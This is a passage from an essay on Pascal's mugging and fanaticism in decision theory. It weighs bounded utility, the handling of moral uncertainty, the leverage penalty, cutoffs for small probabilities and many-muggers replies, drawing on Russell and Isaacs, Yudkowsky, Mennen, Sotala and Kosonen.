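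Eve's problem doesn't depend on unbounded utility, since there is only one apple. Arntzenius and colleagues also adapt McGee's bets for a group of people whose utilities are all bounded. Bet 2, for instance, can be divided among four people, each risking $1 to win $2.25. If the later bets are divided among more and more people, everyone has a favourable bet with small stakes, but the group is certain to lose a dollar.

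Yudkowsky makes a similar objection in *Trust in Bayes*. Like the earlier AIXI example, his involves an agent with bounded utility that always does better by waiting one more step. Each day's delay raises a payment that never reaches $1, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

A bound solves McGee's puzzle, but these examples show that it doesn't solve every puzzle about infinitely many decisions. Once the coin has landed tails, only finitely many of McGee's bets can affect the result. Under a bound, the expected utility of the first n bets therefore approaches the expected utility of the whole series as n grows, so bets that each raise expected utility can't add up to a sure loss. The agent that waits for more money is different because it is promised nearly a dollar at every late step but gets nothing if it waits forever.

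Another practical objection is that nobody can make infinitely many bets. This is a good reply to McGee, but it doesn't help Lin, who makes only one or two choices. Her problem, like the contradictions in Savage's and Christiano's arguments, comes from a single gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes. Nobody could sell her a real ticket, because the seller would need unlimited wealth. But an agent needs preferences about any gamble it thinks it might face, and the mugger claims to have the powers needed to offer this one.

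The reply about Eve doesn't help Lin either, because she isn't choosing from an endless series of better and better plans. In Russell and Isaacs's case, staying at home beats the plan she follows, and no other plan is certain to beat staying at home. Lin could still say that she lacks only the ability to bind herself. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would also excuse people who violate the finite sure-thing principle, which few defenders of expected utility would want to do.

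### How much the arguments establish

The Countable Sure Thing Principle rules out ordinary unbounded utility, but Russell and Isaacs show that it still allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. They describe Maggie, who thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She chooses whichever option gives her the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the principle because there is no endless sequence of outcomes that keep getting better by a factor of two or more. But she would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small.

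The principle therefore permits an agent to be even more fanatical than one who values outcomes linearly. To rule this out, a defender of bounded utility must add the Archimedean axiom, which implies that no outcome is infinitely better than another. Russell and Isaacs don't think rationality requires this axiom.

Even with the axiom, the arguments don't require a low bound. An agent whose utility levels off at 3^^^^3 lives satisfies every principle discussed so far and would still pay almost any mugger. The arguments also don't determine how an agent should value people below the limit. They allow the hard cap, the function that levels off, and a bounded function of total welfare under which every additional person adds the same value. So the arguments don't support the claim that people matter less when there are more of them.

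Other examples count against bounded utility. McGee himself, in a passage that Russell and Isaacs quote, finds it "altogether unreasonable" to suppose that our utilities ought to be bounded. If they were, we should trade a thousand years of utter happiness, starting at some date in the distant future, for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs note that this assumes the chocolate adds the same utility whatever the rest of the future is like. If the chocolate's value also falls as the future gets better, the trade needn't be attractive.

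Arntzenius and colleagues give an example that avoids this assumption. Methuselah says he would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance above zero, however small, of living longer, if the number of extra years were large enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they require an unbounded utility function. Russell and Isaacs find versions of this example about saving large numbers of people especially persuasive, and admit, "we're not sure what to think."

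Methuselah's attitude is the same one that leads people to pay the mugger, so someone who already thinks it unreasonable to pay has little reason to accept the example. But the example still shows that rationality doesn't obviously require a bound. The arguments for a bound show that unbounded utility has significant drawbacks, but they leave considerable doubt about whether utility must be bounded.

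### Giving some credence to unbounded value

An agent that is almost sure that value is bounded may still have to pay the mugger. Suppose it thinks additional people probably add less and less value, but gives some credence to linear valuation. A common proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to treat moral theories like uncertain facts. Each theory assigns every act a score, called its choiceworthiness. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in the theory, adds up the results for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total.

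In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) give the example of a small firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right, and the room on the left has a 50% chance of containing four people. The robot should go left under a utilitarian theory, since this saves two people on average, but right under a theory with an absolute duty to help someone in immediate danger.

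| | Utilitarian theory (credence 0.99) | Duty theory (credence 0.01) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot has only 1 percent credence in the duty theory, which favours going right. It still goes right because that theory's scores are so much larger.

Linear valuation can dominate in the same way. Suppose the agent's credence that the mugger will deliver is 10^(−16), and five dollars is worth 0.001 lives under both theories. If the agent were certain that utility levels off at 10 billion, it would refuse every promise. But if it has credence q in linear valuation, a promise of n people adds at least q × n × 10^(−16) to the weighted total, which exceeds 0.001 once n is above 10^13/q.

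| Credence in linear valuation | Promise that is large enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^13 people |
| One in a thousand | 10^16 |
| One in a million | 10^19 |
| 10^(−30) | 10^43 |

The agent has in effect gone back to giving every additional person a tiny constant value, because one more person adds at least q to the weighted total however many already exist. A small doubt about the bound therefore makes the total unbounded, and the mugger only has to name a larger number.

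Uncertainty about the height of the bound can do the same. If the agent gives 90 percent credence to a limit of 10 billion and 10 percent to a limit of 10^30, the combined limit is about 10^29, and the threshold probability falls from 10^(−13) to about 10^(−32). An agent can even be certain that a limit exists and still have an unbounded utility function. Suppose its credence is 1/2 that the limit is 4, 1/4 that it is 16, 1/8 that it is 64 and so on. The combined limit is 1/2 × 4 + 1/4 × 16 + 1/8 × 64 + ..., which is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble.

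*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that this should not be surprising, because an agent whose only departure from fanaticism is a limit on value still maximises an expectation, in which theories with higher limits count for more. The essay extends the argument to people who think that morality depends on what they care about. Someone unsure whether they care about a good without limit or only up to a point should care about it a great deal in expectation.

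### Whether theories share a scale

The calculation above assumes that a life counts as 1 under both theories. Neither theory implies this, because the unit of each theory's scale is arbitrary. Szabo and colleagues note that the standard proposal requires a common scale, and they assume one too.

Someone who denies that the theories share a common scale can reject the whole calculation, but must then find another way to act under moral uncertainty. Doubt about the exact scale isn't enough, because the mugger can overcome any fixed exchange rate above zero by promising more people. If a life under linear valuation counts for only a millionth of what it counts for under the bounded theory at the present margin, the mugger has to promise a million times as many people. A rate of 1 is also a natural choice here, because the theories agree almost exactly about ordinary rescues.

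Another approach is to rescale the theories so that their scores have the same spread. If we measure the spread only over the options of paying and refusing, the theories have equal stakes, and the agent follows the one in which it has more credence. But the scale then changes whenever the agent gets another option. If we measure the spread over all possible outcomes, linear valuation has an infinite spread, so rescaling reduces the difference between any two outcomes to zero. Linear valuation would then have no influence, even on an agent that was 99 percent sure of it. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that such statistical rescaling does not solve the problem. He also doubts that defenders of the standard proposal can simply borrow a solution to fanaticism from decision theory.

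Szabo and colleagues instead propose two replacements for the weighted average. The first ranks acts by their median score, weighting each theory by the agent's credence in it. The firefighting robot's median scores are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so it goes left. Under this rule, an agent with more than 50 percent credence in the bounded theory refuses the mugger. The second is a trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of credence at the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. If the agent trims 5 percent from each end, a 1 percent credence in linear valuation has no effect on whether it pays.

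The median and the trimmed mean both ignore some serious moral risks. Suppose an act is worth five dollars under a theory with 51 percent credence and is as bad as killing a thousand people under a theory with 49 percent. An agent who uses the median does it, because its median score is higher than that of doing nothing. An agent who uses the trimmed mean avoids this mistake, but gives in to the mugger if their credence in linear valuation is higher than the share trimmed. With a 5 percent trim and a 6 percent credence, the remaining 1 percent is enough for a sufficiently large promise to determine the choice.

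### An ethical claim or a condition on preference

The problem is most serious for someone who thinks that additional people make the world better by less and less. This is a claim about value, and many thoughtful people accept a rival claim, linear valuation, on which each additional person adds the same amount. Nobody could reasonably give linear valuation a credence of zero, and on the standard way of weighing the two theories, even a small credence in it is enough for the mugger's argument to work.

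The bound may instead be a condition on rational preference, as the arguments from Savage, Christiano and the Countable Sure Thing Principle suggest. It then applies to the agent's preferences after the agent has accounted for moral uncertainty. The agent can accept that one world might be 3^^^^3 times as good as another under linear valuation, but still use a bounded function of that goodness to compare risks. If the function levels off at 10 billion, a promise that the mugger has a 10^(−16) chance of keeping is worth at most 10^(−6), which is less than 0.001, whatever credence the agent gives to linear valuation.

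The agent might also doubt that rational preferences must be bounded, as Russell and Isaacs do. If it weighed that possibility by its expected value without a bound, it would be relying on the kind of preference that leads to Lin's losses and Christiano's contradictions, so it has no neutral reason to settle the doubt that way. It can use a bounded function without being certain that every rational agent must, just as people follow other rules of reasoning without being certain of them.

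Anyone who uses this defence gives up the claim that additional people hardly matter. An agent that is completely certain of linear valuation can use the same bounded function and will refuse the same mugger.

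## Refusing the mugger while valuing every person equally

An agent with another reason to refuse the mugger could avoid the drawbacks of bounded utility, including timidity and near-indifference to further victims. It might deny that the mugger's story is as probable as he needs it to be, ignore very small probabilities, or argue that refusing is as likely as paying to bring an enormous reward. In each case, it would still count every additional person in full.

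None of these replies avoids the trilemma that Beckstead and Thomas proved. An agent that only doubts the mugger and otherwise maximises the expected number of lives saved is still fanatical. Given good evidence for the odds, it would let one person die for a 10^(−16) chance of saving 10^17 people.

### A penalty for special positions

Several early readers of Yudkowsky's post wanted to assume that worlds in which many people are harmed are improbable. In an October 2007 comment quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested it was more promising to assume that such harm has little to do with what a random person claims they can cause.

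LessWrong's page *Pascal's Mugging* argues that if one person decides the fate of n others who have no such power in return, only about one in n people can be in that position. Before considering any evidence about who it is, the agent should therefore assign a probability of about 1/n to being that person, which is called the leverage penalty.

Let q be the agent's credence in the mugger's story before accounting for how unlikely the agent's own place in it would be. Accounting for that divides the credence by n, the number of lives promised, so the promise has an expected value of (q/n) × n = q lives. If q is 10^(−16), this is a ten-trillionth of the value of five dollars, whether the mugger names a trillion people or 3^^^^3.

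The leverage penalty isn't enough unless q is also low. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that an agent who gave the mugger a probability of exactly 1/n would still pay, because it would expect to save one life for five dollars. He therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. Expected utilities then converge, because each hypothesis contributes no more than its complexity weight, and those weights sum to at most 1. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because these probabilities can shrink as fast as his fastest-growing payoffs rise and so have no computable lower bound.

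An agent can still believe that a lot depends on what it does. Yudkowsky supposed that 10^80 centuries of future life might depend on the people who have lived on Earth so far, and put the prior chance of being in such a position at about 10^(−68). About 226 bits of evidence would overcome that low prior, and looking around an ordinary room provides far more. A relief worker who could save 2,000 people after an earthquake needs only 11 bits.

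The penalty applies to power over other people. Kosonen notes that it is less convincing when the mugger offers to prolong the agent's own life, as Bostrom's mugger does, because having control over one's own future isn't surprising. A defender of the penalty could count days instead of people, since only one day in a life of 10^18 days can be the day of the mugging. But the mugger could then offer a single moment of unimaginably intense happiness, and counting people or days would no longer help.

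### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky called an agent who applies the penalty rigidly a "Pascal's Muggle", after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter novels. Suppose a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, and the agent refuses. The mugger then tears a hole in the sky to demonstrate his power. The agent still thinks the chance that he will save a googolplex of people is practically zero.

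An agent that gives the mugger's claim a probability of one in a googolplex could never gather enough evidence to believe it. To reach even odds, the agent would need evidence that was a googolplex times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. Yudkowsky's most generous estimate is that a century of sensory experience could favour one hypothesis over another by 10^(10^26) to 1, whereas a googolplex is 10^(10^100). The same agent would have to reject a simple theory of dark energy that fitted every observation if the theory implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

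The agent might still pay. If the evidence is k times as likely when the mugger is honest as when the mugger is lying, the expected value of paying rises from q to about k × q. With q at 10^(−16), the agent pays once k exceeds 10 trillion, whatever number the mugger has named. This is reasonable, but Yudkowsky was uneasy that the agent would hand over its money while almost certain that doing so would do no good.

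He preferred to say that the agent should reconsider its prior. Nobody has the computing power to foresee everything their beliefs imply, so someone who sees a practically impossible event should suspect that they misjudged its probability. On his account, the mugger has to actually produce the hole in the sky to get this result, and asking the agent to imagine it isn't enough.

Mennen, another LessWrong contributor, rejects this last step. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 10^(−12) chance of seeing such a display and would then assign a one-in-a-thousand chance to the mugger being honest. Its credence today that the mugger is honest must be at least 10^(−12) × 10^(−3) = 10^(−15). Otherwise, its current beliefs are inconsistent with how it plans to update them. With that credence, an agent that values lives linearly pays the mugger for any promise of more than a trillion lives.

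The agent could reply that a hallucination, or a much less powerful magician, would still be the best explanation of the hole in the sky. Even if that is right, the agent's credence in the mugger's claim would have to be about as small as one divided by the number of lives promised to protect it from the mugging. Few people who had seen the hole would be that sure the claim was false.

### Mennen's case against linear valuation

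Mennen's other objection to the leverage penalty involves copies of the agent. Suppose 3^^^3 copies exist, and a being with the mugger's powers will approach one of them and kill the rest if that copy refuses to pay. The copies all reason in the same way, so the agent is in effect choosing a policy for all of them. Under this hypothesis, the being is certain to approach one of the copies, so it is no coincidence that some copy gets to decide whether the others live. The hypothesis is very improbable, but the penalty gives no reason to lower its probability to 1/3^^^3.

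Defenders of the penalty answer that the same number of copies might exist in a world whose muggers are all frauds. Such a world is much more probable, and a policy of paying would cost a vast number of copies in it five dollars each. In *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen replies with a larger world, containing (3^^^3)² copies, of whom 3^^^3 meet genuine muggers. The defender can suggest that the muggers in a world of that size might be frauds too, and Mennen can then propose a still larger world. Whether paying is the better policy depends on where one stops, just as the sum of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... depends on where one stops adding.

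If the expected number of people is infinite, linear valuation doesn't determine whether to pay. An agent could keep that number finite only by treating large populations as improbable in themselves, which is the assumption Hanson wanted to replace.

Mennen also argues against linear valuation with examples that don't involve tiny probabilities. Linear valuation implies that a 10 percent chance of a civilisation of 10^102 happy people, with immediate extinction otherwise, is ten times as good as a certain civilisation of 10^100. Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the certain one. In the second example, Alice and Bob are both in danger, the agent can save only one, and a copy of Alice is safely on her way to a distant planet. Mennen counts the copy as a reason to save Bob. The first example is more damaging because someone could value distinct people linearly and still think that a duplicate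 adds less.

The leverage penalty handles promises involving more people and does not affect ordinary rescues, so it does well on two of the three tests. It fails the third, refusing the mugger at a reasonable credence, if a credence of 10^(−15) is reasonable.

A high bound would solve part of the problem. If the agent's utility is linear up to 10^100 lives and rises no further, the penalty never has to push its credence below 10^(−103). About 342 bits of evidence could overcome a credence that low, so the agent could learn that the mugger was honest. Its expected utilities would also converge. But to refuse at Mennen's credence of 10^(−15), the agent would need a bound of no more than 10^12 lives, and it wouldn't need the penalty with a bound that low.

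Mennen finds linear valuation more defensible if all experiences share a fixed total weight. If an agent's own life had 10^(−100) of that weight, nobody could offer the agent more than 10^100 times the value of its life. This is another kind of bound, and Mennen doubts that such a weight exists in nature or that there is any good reason to invent one.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Sotala starts from a common argument for maximising expected value, which is that someone who takes many similar gambles will probably get close to the expected value on average. Suppose a stranger offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and an agent gives him a 10^(−21) chance of succeeding. If the agent accepted such an offer every second for 60 years, that would be about 1.9 billion offers. The chance that none would succeed is 0.999999999998.

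Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability if multiplying it by the number of such deals the agent could make in a lifetime gives less than 1. He concedes that 1 is probably too high, because people would then have no reason to wear seat belts. At a one-in-a-million risk per journey, a thousand long drives result in only 0.001 expected fatal crashes. Sotala considers lowering the figure to 0.001, but has no independent way of choosing it.

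The idea of ignoring small probabilities goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who applied it to the St Petersburg gamble. Kosonen reports some later proposals for a cutoff:

| Proposed by | Cutoff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A personal choice, within reason |

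Any of these cutoffs would let Bostrom's Pascal keep his wallet, since his credence is 10^(−16). But an agent that values every additional person equally would behave very differently just above a cutoff than just below it. Under Monton's cutoff, such an agent wouldn't give a penny for any promise at a probability of 4 × 10^(−16), but at 6 × 10^(−16) it would sacrifice everyone now alive for a promise of 1.4 × 10^25 lives. Kosonen objects that any cutoff will either allow some objectionable choices or rule out some unobjectionable ones.

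Phasing probabilities out gradually doesn't remove the jump. A commenter on Sotala's post concluded that, with large enough stakes, it only moves the jump, perhaps from events expected once in 80 years to events expected once in 8,000 years, and feared that "we really do need something like bounded utility".

### Splitting a risk

A cutoff makes an agent's choices depend on how it describes a risk, as did the rule that let a driver dismiss each mile of a journey. Another commenter on the post imagines that an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. An agent using Buffon's cutoff ignores all of these risks if it considers them separately. But if the risks are independent, the chance of catching at least one disease is about 63 percent, so an agent that considers its overall chance of falling ill should change its diet.

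Kosonen discusses a version called Tail Discounting, which avoids this. The agent ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small amount of probability at each end. The combined probability of the million diseases is much larger than the amount ignored at the bad end, so the agent takes them into account however it lists them.

Tail Discounting doesn't help when the risk is split between people. Kosonen describes an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Suppose 10 million systems each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, and firing each one has a small downside. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995 percent. But if every operator ignores a one-in-a-million chance, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

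The operators could consider their joint chance of success instead. But then whether each operator should fire would depend on how many other systems exist, including distant ones they can't influence. Linear valuation was supposed to avoid that kind of dependence.

Splitting a gamble into stages also causes problems for a probability cutoff. Kosonen uses two lottery tickets to criticise the related proposal that agents should ignore whatever they know won't happen, and the example is also a problem for a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million. Ticket B saves 10 people if the holder guesses at least five numbers correctly, a 1 in 10,000 chance. Ticket A saves a million people if the holder guesses all seven, a 1 in 10 million chance.

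The agent ignores A's chance of winning and values B at 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 lives. But if it holds B and learns that five of its numbers are correct, the chance that the other two are also correct is 1 in 1,000. Ticket A is then worth 1,000 lives and B only 10, so the agent will swap if it can. At present, it sees that future swap as giving up all of B's value. It would therefore pay up to five dollars now to prevent the swap, although it could keep B for free by declining the swap later.

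An agent who ignores probabilities below a cutoff will refuse the mugger as long as the probability that the mugger's claim is true falls below it, however large a number the mugger names. But the cutoff does worse on ordinary judgments. Under Condorcet's cutoff, even an agent who values every person equally would place no value on removing a one-in-ten-million risk to eight billion people.

Adding a bound to Monton's cutoff limits the jump in how much an agent would give up at the cutoff. With a remaining value of 10^24 lives, the agent can give great weight to future generations and still refuse Bostrom's mugger, which it couldn't do with that bound alone. But just above the cutoff, it would give up as many as 500 million lives. This amount would fall to five dollars only if the remaining value were no more than 2 × 10^12 lives. The agent would then refuse the mugger below the cutoff even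 if it ignored no probabilities.

Another commenter on Sotala's post favours a cutoff of one in ten billion. The commenter argues that at least one of the roughly ten billion people alive must be completely out of touch with reality, and that nobody can be sure of not being that person. Someone replied that we have a different reason for disregarding this possibility, since we can't tell what would be a good choice if it were true. The many-muggers reply is based on a similar thought.

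### Rewards for refusing

In the last part of the dialogue by Hiller and Hasan, a stranger appears in the alley and asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. One of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for turning the offer down. This is outlandish, but Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger mentioned a remote reward for paying but not the equally remote rewards for refusing. When Pascal considers both, they cancel, leaving only the loss of his wallet.

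This reply avoids the problems with splitting because it doesn't use a cutoff. The mugger objects that Pascal could dismiss the danger of being knocked out by dividing the next few seconds into quadrillionths, each with a minute risk. The stranger answers that moving away lowers the risk at every instant, and no matching risk from moving cancels that benefit. The same reasoning applies to the operator of an asteroid defence system, because holding fire offers no equal chance of stopping the asteroid.

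The difficulty is how exactly the two sides must match. Suppose Pascal gives a probability of about 10^(−16) both to the reward for paying and to an equal reward for refusing, and values his wallet at one happy day. If the reward for paying is slightly more likely, he should still refuse as long as the difference is no greater than this:

| Happy days promised | Largest difference, as a share of 10^(−16) |
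|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1 percent |
| 10^20 | 0.01 percent |
| 10^30 | one part in 10^14 |
| 3^^^^3 | about one part in 3^^^^3 |

Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal has no reason to assign more expected value to one side than to the other. That may be enough for the first row. For the last row, Pascal would need a reason to think the two sides exactly equal, and lacking a reason to favour either doesn't provide that. Yudkowsky adds that even if saving people and killing them were equally likely before the mugger spoke, his saying "save" would upset the balance unless he was exactly as likely to say it whether he intended to save people or kill them.

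Hiller and Hasan doubt that the mugger's word should count in his favour. Someone with the powers he claims would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that he doesn't have them. If beings with these powers are a hundredth as likely as other people to ask, the request divides the odds that he has them by about 100. This is a good reason for Pascal to lower his credence, but the mugger can compensate by promising 100 times as much, unless the rewards for paying and refusing are exactly balanced.

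A small difference could also favour refusing. With enough at stake, an agent who values every additional person equally would then sacrifice almost anything to avoid handing over five dollars, which is no more sensible than paying.

Another problem with matching possibilities one by one is that, when there are infinitely many, the result can depend on how they are paired. Hiller and Hasan let Pascal discount a series of remote rewards if he can pair each with a reward for the opposite choice. Suppose the rewards for paying contribute 1 + 1 + 1 + ... to the expected value, and the rewards for refusing contribute the same. If Pascal pairs the terms in order, none are left over. But if he pairs the first reward for refusing with the second for paying, the second with the third, and so on, the first reward for paying is left over.

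The many-muggers reply doesn't change ordinary judgments, and it gives Pascal a fair case for refusing Bostrom's offer at a credence of 10^(−16). But unless the balance is exact, the mugger can still succeed by naming a larger number.

An upper limit on utility prevents that, and the limit can be higher if the credences on the two sides roughly balance. Let p be the credence on each side, f the largest difference between the two credences as a share of p, and R the remaining value. The agent refuses whenever f × p × R is no more than the price. With p at 10^(−16) and a price of 0.001, R can be at most 10^13 with a bound alone, or 10^15 if the two credences agree to within 1 percent. For an R of 10^24, they would have to agree to within one part in 100 billion.
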